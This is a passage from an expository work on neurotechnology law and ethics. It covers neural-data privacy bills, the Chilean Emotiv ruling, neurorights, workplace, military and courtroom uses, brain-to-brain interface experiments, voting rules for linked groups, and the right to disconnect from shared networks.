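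Two Illinois bills could strengthen enforcement. Under SB 2994, a person could claim at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Under HB 5179, anyone whose neural data a company unlawfully passed on would be presumed to have suffered $10,000 of damage. That presumption would be useful because it is hard to prove how much a leaked brain recording has harmed someone.

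### The MIND Act and the case for regulating use

At the federal level, wearers outside health care rely mainly on the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It would have an easy case against a company that promised not to sell brain recordings and then sold them, but a harder one against a company whose terms reserved the right to sell them. In 2024, a Neurorights Foundation survey cited by Davis Wright Tremaine found that 29 of 30 consumer companies appeared to allow access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC has to proceed case by case and cannot regulate medical devices directly. The FTC's cases can lead to remedies, but wearers can't start a case themselves.

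Three Democratic senators announced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. The bill mainly calls for research. The FTC would have a year to report on how well existing laws protect neural data and what further powers it needs, and the White House science office would write guidance for federal agencies that collect such data. By May 2026 the bill had not advanced, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected no movement in an election year. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it passed, wearers would gain nothing directly until someone acted on the report.

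The debate over the bill is partly about whether neural data should be a legal category at all. José Muñoz, a researcher at Harvard, argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) that the law should focus on what people do with the data, which would protect the people it comes from without hampering basic research. The legal scholar Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, considers protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about a person's mind from other information. Victory gives the example of software that infers emotions from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech. It makes little difference to the person whether a company reaches the same conclusion from these signals or from neural data.

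Rules based on use are hard to enforce because outsiders can rarely see how a company uses data. An inspector can more easily check whether a headset records brain signals than whether a team has used last year's recordings to predict who will fall ill. Data also outlasts its first use, and a better model in 2030 may extract more from a recording that reveals little today. CSIS notes that technology companies tend to prefer regulation based on risk. Their preference doesn't make this approach wrong, but it would usually let them collect more data.

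For implants, however, the case for regulating use is especially strong. Someone who dislikes a wristband's terms can take it off. A person who speaks through an implant has to let it read her brain, so she could use a right to refuse collection only by giving up speech. She needs a rule that the company may use the signals only to run her device unless she agrees to other uses. The best law would probably combine this with a strict limit, which an inspector can check, on how long companies may keep raw recordings.

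Some scholars would go further and make companies fiduciaries, required to act in the user's interest as a doctor or trustee is, whatever the terms of service said. This would spare wearers the need to read and understand every agreement. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders when their interests conflict. Their objection is strong against a company that depends on advertising but weaker against one that sells implants, although even that company might be tempted to sell data if it sold few implants.

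### Girardi's case against Emotiv

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, who had championed the amendment as a senator, later bought an EEG headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company, and chose the free licence. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi in court, explains that users could get their own recordings only by paying for a "Pro" licence. Without one, their data stayed in Emotiv's cloud even after they deleted their accounts. The privacy policy Girardi accepted also let the company share his data with others for purposes he had not specifically approved.

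He sued, and in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated his constitutional rights. It was the first such ruling by any court on brain data from a consumer device. According to CSIS, the court ordered the company to delete his data.

The ruling shows that accepting a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean consenting to everything in it, which is important for anyone who signs a broad form before brain surgery. It also shows the limits of a legal remedy. Girardi was an unusually well-informed customer with expert supporters, and he won only after the company had collected the data. Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. An implant wearer who sued the only company able to maintain her device would also risk much more than Girardi, who used a headset.

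### New rights for the mind, or better use of old ones

Campaigners for "neurorights" want more countries to follow Chile. In *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2022), Genser, Herrmann and Yuste argue that existing treaties do not protect people adequately. Their organisation, the Neurorights Foundation, proposes rights to mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from bias.

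The case for such rights starts with the age of the main human rights treaties. Diplomats wrote them when nobody could record or alter a person's brain activity outside a hospital. The treaties protect freedom of thought absolutely, but courts have rarely had to decide what would violate it. They also protect privacy, but allow governments to interfere with it for reasons such as public safety. Someone who fears that the police will one day want her implant's recordings may therefore want a right that explicitly covers them.

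Opponents of new rights, as Zhu and colleagues describe them, reply that existing protections for the brain, mind and thought are broad enough, and that courts and legislatures should develop them. A right to privacy that covers letters and telephone calls can surely cover brain recordings. New rights can also weaken old ones by implying that the old ones didn't already protect the mind. The UN Human Rights Council leans toward this view. In resolution 58/6, it stresses the importance of applying the existing framework, while noting that neurotechnologies may lack adequate regulation.

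Girardi's victory gives the campaigners limited support, because keeping a customer's data after he has closed his account, and using it for research he never approved, would be a problem under ordinary data protection law in much of the world. Chileans' ability to take a constitutional complaint straight to a court may have helped him most. Vermont's six new rights, by contrast, come with no procedure for enforcing them. For data, then, enforcement seems to matter more than new wording.

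The case for new rights is stronger when a device changes the person. A patient whose stimulator gradually makes him reckless has lost no data, and if he consented to the operation, a court might not find that anyone assaulted him. A right against unauthorised changes to one's personality would at least fit his complaint. Someone would still have to judge which changes he had authorised, and the interviews with stimulator patients suggest this will often be hard.

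UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has tried to set a common standard. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology on 5 November 2025, and it took effect a week later. UNESCO described it as the first global framework of its kind in an announcement reproduced in Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025). In the recommendation, UNESCO asks governments to keep neurotechnology affordable and protect the human mind from intrusion. It advises against using the technology on children except for treatment, warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity, and calls for explicit consent and clear information for consumers.

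Governments are supposed to report on what they have done, but the recommendation does not bind them, and no court can enforce it against a company. It gives a wearer no control or remedy until her country turns it into law. It may be most useful to legislators, who can borrow from it instead of each inventing a new definition.

### Employers

Consent means less when an employer asks an employee for it. Researchers have studied whether a brain-reading headset could help drivers brake sooner, and a haulage firm might want its drivers to wear one that warns of drowsiness. A driver could refuse, but he might lose his job.

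California's Assembly Bill 1883, as introduced in 2026, would ban employers from using workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognise emotions, faces or gait. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors could enforce the ban, with penalties of up to 500 dollars per employee for each violation, and workers could sue. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that companies, lawmakers and unions were still competing to shape how employers could use brain data. It is unclear whether the ban became law.

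The EU's AI Act instead regulates the use. It bans AI that infers workers' emotions from their bodies, except for medical or safety reasons, and it doesn't count tiredness as an emotion. The haulage firm's headset could be legal under the AI Act in Germany if it detected only drowsiness, but not if it also reported which drivers were bored or angry. California's bill would prohibit the headset in both cases. It might still allow cameras that track where workers look, which factories already use in training.

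A ban on the source of the data is simpler to enforce, and workers can more easily tell when someone has broken it. But if the ban is badly worded, an employer might be nervous about letting an employee who already types through an implant connect it to an office computer. Legislators could avoid this by exempting devices that a worker brings for her own use, as long as the employer receives only the text and not the brain signals behind it.

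Illinois's SB 2994 would protect such workers more directly. With some exceptions, employers could not ask for a person's neural data, require anyone to use neurotechnology as a condition of employment, or treat employees differently based on that data. This would give workers real control, since they could refuse beforehand and sue if the employer punished them for refusing.

### Soldiers

Armed forces have more power over their members than any civilian employer has. *Neurotechnologies and Their Implications for International Peace and Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that military laboratories are exploring ways to enhance soldiers, including direct links between brains and uncrewed vehicles. GAO describes US research into whether fighter pilots could fly by hand while operating radar through a BCI. The US work is mainly on wearable devices,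 and implants for healthy soldiers are still only a prospect.

No US statute appears to settle whether a soldier could refuse such an implant. The answer would probably depend on whether a regulator had approved it. While the implant was experimental, federal law would generally require the soldier's informed consent, as it does for other military research on people. The president can waive consent in a particular military operation, but that power concerns unapproved drugs. After approval, a commander might argue that the implant was like a compulsory vaccination. The comparison is weak, because a vaccine doesn't require brain surgery or let anyone adjust the soldier afterwards. But a court would have to agree, and courts usually defer to the armed forces on military needs.

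Formal consent might not protect a soldier much. If only soldiers with implants could fly certain missions, those without them would lose promotions, and a soldier who sees her whole unit volunteer may find it hard to refuse. Guaranteeing an equivalent post to anyone who declines an implant would be a useful safeguard.

Once a soldier with an implant became a civilian, the army could hardly order surgeons to operate on her, but it could switch off classified software or stop maintaining the device. She would be in much the same position as Second Sight's customers, except that secrecy might prevent an outside engineer from helping. In 2020 France's military ethics committee approved research on enhanced soldiers but advised against changes that could endanger their return to civilian life. The advice gives soldiers no rights over their implants, but by its standard an army should settle before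 the operation whether the soldier may keep the device, what it will still do after she leaves, and who will pay for its upkeep or removal.

### Courts and police

Police in India have used brain-wave tests on suspects since the 2000s. Inside BCI (2026), a trade publication, describes how a suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software checks for signs that he experienced the events. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that forcing a person to take a related test violates the right against self-incrimination. Voluntary tests remain legal, and some suspects request one to clear their names. The ruling lets suspects decide whether to be tested, at least if they can refuse without seeming guilty.

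UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a broader ban in a report to the General Assembly dated 27 August 2026 (A/81/351). He wants states to prohibit any compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the justice system, including lie detection, predictions about a person, programs that claim to decode thoughts or memories, and stimulation that alters the brain. Voluntary use would require informed consent that the person can withdraw, and access to an independent lawyer. Courts should examine such consent with particular care, because a prisoner who accepts a brain stimulator in the hope of early release is hardly choosing freely.

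The report also covers people who have no contact with police scientists. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) highlights the report's warning that governments could obtain recordings from gaming or wellness devices, or that lawyers could introduce them as evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine similarly raises the possibility that a court could demand data from a focus-tracking device in a custody dispute. A parent who bought a headset to help her concentrate might then have to explain her evening lapses in attention to a judge.

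Canadian courts have already considered evidence about the brain in criminal and civil cases, without treating it as decisive, according to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law*. The same caution is sensible with evidence from implants, since decoders only estimate what brain signals mean.

Ruth's case would test how far the ban should reach. A prosecutor who demanded her arm's records to prove that she meant to burn her brother would be using neurotechnology to claim knowledge of her intentions. Guterres wants states to prohibit this when it is compulsory. But the same records might prove that the copilot overrode her, and she should be free to use them in her defence. One workable rule would let courts order the release of the copilot's commands and the arm's movements, which show what the machine did, but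 let her decide whether to release the underlying brain signals. This would make some cases harder to solve, as a defendant's silence already does.

The Secretary-General's recommendations have no timetable and do not bind governments. If a state adopted them, its courts could exclude evidence obtained in violation of freedom of thought. The police would already have seen the recordings by then, so a wearer who wants control has to rely on a more practical safeguard, such as a device that never stores them.

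## What changes when implanted people are linked to each other

A device that never stores its wearer's brain signals can still pass them on to someone else. People with implants can be linked in three main ways. Their devices can exchange data, for example when a company pools recordings from many wearers and retrains everyone's decoder on them. Several people can steer one machine, which combines their commands. Or, in a brain-to-brain interface, a computer can record signals from one nervous system and deliver them to another.

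| Link | What passes through it | How much it carries today | How a person can stop taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices exchanging data | Recordings, settings, trained models | Millions of measurements a second | Withdraw consent, where the law or the contract allows it |
| Several people steering one machine | Each person's command to the machine | A direction or position, continuously updated | Give no command |
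| Signals between nervous systems | A pulse, a flash of light, a touch or a forced movement | Usually one yes-or-no answer at a time | Send nothing, or switch off the stimulator |

Devices can exchange far more information than brains can. Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015), in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, linked rats using equipment that could take 40,000 samples a second on each of 64 channels, or about 2.6 million in total. The links between the rats carried at most one bit per trial, enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

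*Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey of what 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, could do for BCIs, describes proposals for an "Internet of Brains" and predicts that 6G will make such ideas practical. A faster network would help devices exchange recordings, but it would do little for links between brains, because the slow part is getting a meaningful signal out of one brain and into another.

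### A pulse from one arm to another

The engineer Kevin Warwick linked his nervous system to his wife's in 2002. Warwick recounts in *Upgrading Humans via Implants* that surgeons in Oxford inserted an array of 100 tiny electrodes into the main nerve of his left forearm on 14 March and removed it 96 days later. His wife, Irena, had a simpler set-up for one afternoon. *The Bionic Connection* (Selim and Drinkell, 2002) describes three wires coming out of her skin just above the wrist. When she moved a finger or clenched her fist, a computer detected the impulses in her nerve and sent a signal over the internet to a second computer, which radioed it to the circuitry on his arm. Warwick, who was blindfolded, felt a tingle like a mild electric shock.

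Warwick (2007) reports that the link also worked in the other direction: when his wife moved her hand three times, he received three pulses. He called this communication telegraphic, which seems fair. From each pulse he could tell that she had moved, but not how or why. The couple could have agreed on a code, as telegraph operators did, but the meaning would then have come from their agreement rather than from the nerve signal. His brain took several weeks to learn to identify the injected currents accurately.

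*Thought communication and control* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2004) presents the link as a first step towards connecting two brains and communicating thoughts. The neuroscientist John Chapin, who had used implants to steer rats, told Selim and Drinkell that thought-to-thought communication was "effectively impossible" because abstract thought and emotion are spread throughout the brain. Warwick replied that the brain adapts remarkably well to new information. The evidence so far favours Chapin, since no link has carried anything like an abstract thought.

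### Monkeys sharing an arm and rats passing on a signal

In July 2015, Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University published two experiments on what it called brainets, networks of animal brains that work together on a task.

In the first, monkeys with brain implants sat in separate rooms and steered one virtual arm that they all saw on their screens. Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, began with two monkeys, each of which had half the control over every movement:

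x = ½x₁ + ½x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the horizontal positions that the decoders read from the two monkeys, and x is the arm's horizontal position. The same rule applied to the vertical position. This is the averaging rule for a wearer and a copilot, with a second brain replacing the copilot. As the two animals practised, the delay between their reactions fell from about 200 milliseconds to about 10.

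Three monkeys then steered the arm in three dimensions. Each monkey controlled two dimensions, so two monkeys shared control of each dimension. Their success rate rose from 20 percent in the first session to 78 percent in the eleventh. If one monkey stopped contributing, the other two could still reach the target, but they had to produce larger movements. This is because, under the averaging rule, when x₂ is 0, the first monkey must double x₁ to move the arm equally far.

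In another version, one monkey controlled only the horizontal position and the other only the vertical. The researchers also decoded each monkey's signals for the direction it did not control, but did not use them to move the arm. These signals would have taken the arm to the target in 26 percent of trials early on, but in only 12 percent after three weeks of training. Each brain seems to have adapted to its own part of the task. If people adapted in the same way, someone who left a shared system might need to relearn how to steer alone.

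The monkeys coordinated only by watching the arm, because no signals entered their brains. The rats in the second experiment had implants that could record from and stimulate the brain's touch area, but some tasks still involved no exchange between brains. In one, all four rats received the same burst of pulses and earned water if their brain activity then became synchronised. In another, the group's pooled brain activity distinguished two patterns of pulses in 74 percent of trials, compared with 61 percent for individual rats.

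In the memory task, signals did pass from brain to brain. Pais-Vieira and colleagues stimulated one rat with one of two patterns, and a computer decoded the pattern from the rat's brain activity. The computer then stimulated a second rat with the decoded pattern, repeated the process with a third, and returned the pattern to the first. All four steps succeeded in 35 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent by guessing and 16 percent when a single rat did four steps in a row. If every step was equally reliable, each succeeded about 77 percent of the time, since 0.77⁴ is about 0.35. A yes-or-no signal with that reliability carries only about 0.22 bits.

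The experiment became best known for a task in which three rats forecast rain. One rat received a pattern of pulses for rising or falling temperature, and the other two received a pattern for rising or falling air pressure. A computer decoded their responses, applied the rule that rising temperature and falling pressure make rain more likely, and stimulated all three rats with a pattern for the answer. The process gave the right result 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without stimulation. The rats only distinguished patterns of pulses, and the rule about the weather was in the software, so the researchers controlled the forecast.

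### BrainNet's two senders and one receiver

People had already exchanged simple signals between brains without surgery. In 2013, Rajesh Rao and colleagues at the University of Washington used a cap to detect one person's intention to move, then stimulated another person's motor cortex with a magnetic pulse. Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues used similar recording and stimulation to send a message between people in India and France (*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, 2014).

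Rao's group then linked three people at once. In *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018), five groups of three played a game like Tetris, in which a falling block has to fit a gap. Two "senders" could see the whole screen. The "receiver" could not see the gap but had to decide whether to rotate the block.

Each sender answered by focusing on one of two lights, which flashed 17 times a second for "rotate" and 15 times a second for "do not rotate". The flashing produces a matching rhythm in the brain that an EEG cap can detect. A magnetic pulse at the back of the receiver's head then produced a brief flash in their vision for "rotate" and no flash for "do not rotate". The receiver decided using the same kind of lights. The senders saw the result and could send a correction before the block landed.

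The groups placed the block correctly in an average of 13 out of 16 trials, or 81 percent. To test whether receivers could learn whom to trust, the software falsified one sender's answer in 10 of the 16 trials. Over the session, receivers increasingly followed the reliable sender.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much information reached the receiver. Mutual information tells how much one person's decision reveals about another's:

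MI = Σ p(r, s) log₂ [p(r, s) / (p(r) p(s))]

Here r is the receiver's decision, s is the sender's, and the sum covers all four combinations. The result would be 1 bit if the receiver always copied a sender who said "rotate" half the time, and 0 if their decisions were unrelated. It was 0.336 bits for the reliable senders and 0.051 for the unreliable ones. The researchers estimate that the small sample could bias these figures by about 0.045. This matters little for the reliable senders, but it could account for almost all of the information that seemed to come from the unreliable ones.

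BrainNet was an advance because all three people knew what they were doing and the receiver combined information from two senders. But it was a much worse way to communicate than speech. Each exchange carried at most one bit and required a lot of equipment, and a sender who can look at a light can usually press a button instead. The groups also performed significantly worse than the reliable senders did alone.

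### One person's brain and another person's hand

In a more recent experiment, a paralysed man named Thomas used a brain implant to move other people's hands by stimulating their muscles, according to the 2025 preprint *Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch*. National Geographic reports that surgeons had placed five electrode arrays in his brain in 2023, two in the area that controls movement and three in the area for touch.

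A computer decoded Thomas's intention to move and stimulated the muscles of an able-bodied volunteer, whose hand closed around an object. Stimulation of Thomas's own brain gave him a sense of the object's firmness. In blindfolded trials, he identified objects by firmness with 64 percent accuracy. His commands also drove stimulation of the spinal cord and muscles of a person with an impaired arm, and together they poured from a bottle successfully in 94 percent of attempts.

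These results come from one implanted man and a few partners, but they are more useful than a game of Tetris because the partner with the impaired arm also benefited. The link divided control unequally. Thomas chose when his partner's hand closed. The partner could presumably end the session, but had much less control during a movement because strong muscle stimulation is hard to resist.

Some links carry more information but leave the receiver with even less freedom. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* describes a person in an EEG cap who steered two implanted mice with eight commands, such as left for one mouse and right for the other. Each command carries up to 3 bits, three times BrainNet's limit. BrainNet's receiver could ignore a flash of light, but the mice received current in the part of the brain that makes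 them turn. A receiver's freedom depends more on where the signal enters the nervous system than on how much information it carries.

In both Warwick's experiment and Thomas's, only one person had an implant. Linking two people who both have brain implants still seems to be only a proposal. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* asks whether two people recovering from strokes could help each other through connected devices. Shared control of machines is closer to everyday use. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* (Al-Bander, 2026) describes a system in which several people used EEG to coordinate several robots. The robots planned much of their own movement, which reduced the users' workload.

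### When accuracy and shared control conflict

BrainNet's receivers had to decide how much weight to give each sender. A program could set these weights for a linked group, but the weights that produce the fewest mistakes may leave some members with no influence.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe jointly supervise a delivery robot, and each signals whether the road ahead is clear. Ana is right 90 percent of the time, and Ben and Chloe are each right 60 percent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and the road is equally likely to be clear or blocked. A majority vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

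(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.792

The group is therefore right 79.2 percent of the time, which is worse than Ana alone. The most accurate rule gives each person a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that they are right:

w = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Ana's weight is ln 9, or about 2.20. Ben and Chloe each have ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so even together they cannot outvote her. When Ben and Chloe both say the road is clear and Ana says it is blocked, the odds are still 4 to 1 that she is right. To be as accurate as possible, the program should follow her every time, which makes the group right 90 percent of the time.

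One way to measure a member's control is to ask how often changing that member's vote would change the result:

| Rule | Group is right | Ana's vote decides | Ben's vote decides | Chloe's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 79.2% | 48% | 42% | 42% |
| Log-odds weights | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(Under majority rule, more than one vote can be decisive at the same time, so the percentages add up to more than 100.)

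Ben and Chloe could wear their devices all day and send thousands of signals without ever affecting the robot. They might not notice, because they would usually agree with what it did. It would take six people as accurate as Ben, all in agreement, to outvote Ana.

Ana's control also depends on the program's estimate of her accuracy. If she became tired and was right only 55 percent of the time, a program that kept following her would also be right 55 percent of the time, while a majority vote would be right 62.4 percent of the time. Whoever decides how often to update the weights therefore has some control over the robot. A program can also reduce a member's influence without anyone choosing to do so. The rats' decoder gave more weight to the neurons that best distinguished the two patterns, whichever rat they were in.

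Ben and Chloe would probably be wise to let Ana decide a question such as whether the road is clear. But if the three share a wheelchair-accessible van and are choosing where to spend the afternoon, there is no correct answer. A program that learned to follow Ana because it could decode her signals most reliably would just be giving her what she wanted. Log-odds weights make sense for questions of fact, but equal votes seem better for questions of preference, and the designer has to specify which kind of question the program is handling.

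### Who controls a group's judgment

Even equal votes don't settle who controls the result. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss a problem known as the discursive dilemma, which arises when a group votes on several connected questions. Suppose the robot should cross a bridge only if the road is clear and the bridge can bear its weight:

| | Is the road clear? | Can the bridge bear the weight? | Should the robot cross? |
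|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group's majority views are inconsistent even though each member's own views are consistent. Most members think the road is clear and most think the bridge is strong enough, yet most are against crossing. The robot crosses if the program counts votes on the two conditions, but stays where it is if the program counts votes on the action.

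Better voting software can't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can treat all members alike, treat all questions alike and still guarantee consistent answers for every possible set of votes. To act consistently, a group must sometimes adopt a judgment that most of its members reject. This is partly why List and Pettit regard some organised groups, such as companies and courts, as agents in their own right, which form judgments and act on them as a unit.

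If the robot crosses, it does what Ben and Chloe both opposed, even though each had an equal vote. Whoever decided that the program should count votes on the conditions had more influence over this outcome than either of them. On a committee, they would probably notice the contradiction and object, but a program could combine three people's brain signals and start the robot before any of them knew they disagreed.

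A second vote would help. The program could show the three members where their answers conflict and wait while they reconsider, much as BrainNet's senders could respond to the receiver's first decision. This takes time, so it would work better for a delivery robot than for a car about to crash. For urgent decisions, they could agree beforehand on a safe default, such as stopping.

Linking brains does not by itself create a group agent. The monkeys moved one arm together, but the system only averaged their signals and formed no judgment of its own. BrainNet's receiver was closer to a person taking advice from two others. A company can be a group agent without any implants, because it has procedures for reaching decisions and keeping to them. A linked group's procedures also determine who controls it, and better electrodes would not change them.

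### Members of a group or nodes on a network

Warwick was enthusiastic about linking people, but he also stated the main worry about it. In *Transhumanism* (2016), he asks whether it is morally acceptable for enhanced people to become "mere nodes on an intelligent machine network". He argues that someone who wears glasses remains autonomous, even if the glasses contain a computer, but that connecting a person's nervous system to a network allows others to compromise that autonomy. In an earlier article, *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), he warned that people joined to machines might act against humanity's interests.

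Warwick's comparison with glasses is too simple. Glasses that played persuasive advice all day could influence someone far more than signals sent one bit at a time through a magnetic coil. But he is right that a direct connection can remove a person's chance to doubt a message before acting on it, because a signal to the motor cortex may produce the movement first. *What will this do to me and my brain?* (Hildt, 2015) concentrates on the person who receives such signals because the message reaches the brain without passing through the senses.

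BrainNet's receiver could interpret the flashes and decide how to respond. A signal that arrived as a mood or a hunch would be harder to resist, because the receiver might not realise that it came from someone else. No one can yet send a particular hunch, but stimulation can already change moods. *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* (Hildt, 2019) discusses autonomy and informed consent in light of BrainNet. If the group can change, someone who agrees to receive signals from its current members has not agreed to receive them from whoever joins later, so each new sender should need the receiver's permission.

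*When “I” Becomes “We”* (Trimper, Wolpe and Rommelfanger, 2014) raised questions of responsibility, identity and privacy soon after the first brain-to-brain experiments. Responsibility usually depends on both control and knowledge, and BrainNet's design shows how it could become complicated. Only the receiver controlled the block, but he or she had to rely on the senders to see the gap. If the block had been a crane load that hit a worker, each of them would have met only one of the two conditions.

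*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a 2025 paper that mistakenly describes BrainNet as linking up to five people, suggests considering a collective model of responsibility for such cases. Making the group liable would at least let the worker claim compensation without having to establish who sent which signal. But if one sender had deliberately given a false answer, it would be unfair to blame the others equally. As with Ruth's robotic arm, the group could pay first and then recover the money from that sender, if the system had kept records.

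*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog et al., 2023) questions whether such adjustments will always be enough. It suggests that technologies for shared sensing, thinking and decision-making may require people to rethink the common assumption that ideas about individuals, such as autonomy, identity and responsibility, also apply to groups. This is a fair point, because the technologies differ so much. Three people who vote on a robot's route still have separate views. If a link let them share memories and feelings, it might be unclear whose view a given signal expressed, and counting votes would make little sense.

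*When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a range of imagined pairs, from loosely connected people to fully merged minds. The possible harms include loss of identity and privacy, and psychological domination of one partner by the other. Domination doesn't require a complete merger. If Ana's signals were strong and Ben's were weak, the weights a program gives those signals could be enough for her to dominate him.

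John Danaher and Steve Petersen take the opposite view in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, arguing that a society of closely joined minds is plausible enough to take seriously and could be a good way to live. They think people should be open to forms of value that a society of separate individuals may not offer. Their case is stronger than it may sound, because musicians in an orchestra gladly give up some independence to make something none of them could make alone, and many couples prefer to decide things together. If two people could share a feeling directly, it is hard to see why refusing would always be wiser.

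An orchestra is a limited comparison, though, because the musicians go home afterwards and can think about the evening on their own, criticize the conductor and decide not to come back. Members of a hivemind might all report that they were happy, but the link might be shaping those reports. As with the patient who wanted more stimulation because it made him happier, the best evidence would come from asking them again after some time without the link. The case for a hivemind is much more convincing if its members can leave and sometimes do.

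### When leaving is costly

A right to disconnect would let any member end a link at any time without giving a reason. It answers Warwick's worry well when leaving is easy, because someone who can leave whenever they like is hardly a mere node. Irena Warwick could take out her electrodes at the end of the afternoon, and a BrainNet receiver could take off the cap.

The right to leave protects people less as leaving becomes more expensive. A member will stay as long as the link's demands cost her less each month than the link is worth to her plus what being without it would cost. If the link is worth 200 euros a month and being without it would cost 50, whoever runs the network can impose demands that cost her almost 250 euros a month before she leaves. If she would have to pay a carer 1,500 euros a month to replace what the link does for her, that limit rises to almost 1,700 euros, even though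 her legal right is the same.

Leaving can also burden other members. When one monkey stopped contributing, the others had to work harder. If Thomas disconnected while his partner was pouring, the partner's arm could stop in mid-air. A person who knows that others depend on her may stay out of loyalty or because they pressure her. Requiring a short notice period would be reasonable when people share a machine for daily tasks, but not when signals enter someone's brain, because she might have to endure unwanted stimulation until the notice ran out.

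Several measures could make leaving easier. The most important is for each implant to keep working by itself. A woman who speaks through an implant should be able to leave a shared network and keep her voice, even if her decoder becomes somewhat less accurate without the other members' data. Her device should also keep a copy of her last individual settings so she doesn't have to start again. Employers should not be able to dismiss her for leaving, and members who need her help should be able to get it elsewhere. These measures reduce *k*, which makes the right to leave more useful.

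They can't undo everything that has happened. A model trained on her signals will still reflect them after she leaves, and other members will remember what they learned about her. If her brain had adapted to doing only part of a task, as the monkeys' brains seem to have done, she might need months of training to do the whole task alone. Rita Leggett's grief after losing her implant suggests that losing a close link to other people could be at least as painful.

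Some people would have more to fear from being disconnected than from being unable to leave. A company that could disconnect a member for complaining would have nearly as much power over her as one that could keep her connected against her will. People who depend on a link therefore need protection against exclusion as well as the right to leave, and they need a say in the network's rules.

The right is weakest for the merged minds that Zohny and Savulescu imagine. If two people had shared thoughts for so long that neither could tell whose memories were whose, one might want to separate while the other didn't. Disconnecting them might restore one person's independence but destroy much of what the other regarded as himself. It would be safer to require repeated consent before a link could become that close. Clinicians could switch it off for a week every few months and reconnect the two people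 only if each, on their own, still wanted it.

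## Individual control and collective control compared

Asking each member of a linked pair separately whether to reconnect leaves the decision with individuals. Many other decisions about implants affect people whose wishes conflict. Under individual control, the wearer decides and nobody can overrule her. Under collective control, a group decides by an agreed procedure, and the decision binds members who disagree. The group might be all the wearers of one device, a profession, or a country acting through its parliament. Its members don't need linked brains, and none of them has to be a wearer.

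### The wearer's claim to decide

A wearer's first claim to control is that the device affects her body. A surgeon usually has to open her skull to place a brain implant, and any current it delivers passes through her tissue. She also knows what she wants the device for. A clinician can measure a speech decoder's accuracy, but only the wearer knows whether she would prefer speed or accuracy in an argument with her sister. She also bears most of the risk and does much of the work. Ian Burkhart, whom a diving accident paralysed from the chest down in 2010, had 96 electrodes in his brain for seven and a half years. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he went to the laboratory two or three days a week for four hours at a time, which he described as easily a part-time job.

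These arguments support different amounts of control. A wearer's claim to her own body is an excellent reason to give her a veto, so she should be able to refuse an update or have a stimulator switched off. It is a poor reason to make a company write the software she prefers, just as a patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't oblige a surgeon to invent one. Knowing her own aims is a reason to let her choose among the existing settings. Bearing the risk is a reason to give her a say in proportion to that risk, but then anyone else the device could hurt should have a say too, including Paul, whose hand was under the mug.

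Her control also has practical limits. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that users cannot easily see how a model interprets their brain signals or check whether the interpretation is right. If a speech implant begins to produce blunter sentences, its wearer can't tell whether the decoder, the language model or her own mood has changed. She can compare two versions, which works for common errors but much less well for rare ones or for a slow drift in what the model suggests she say.

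She may also have only one supplier. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) describes companies that lock in customers the way phone and cloud businesses do. The foundation, which campaigns for open data and software, wants people to be able to take their trained neural profile (what a decoder has learned about them) to another company's hardware. This would help someone with a headset a great deal. For someone with an implant, new hardware means another operation, so the right to transfer her profile helps her little unless a second company can run its software on the implant she already has.

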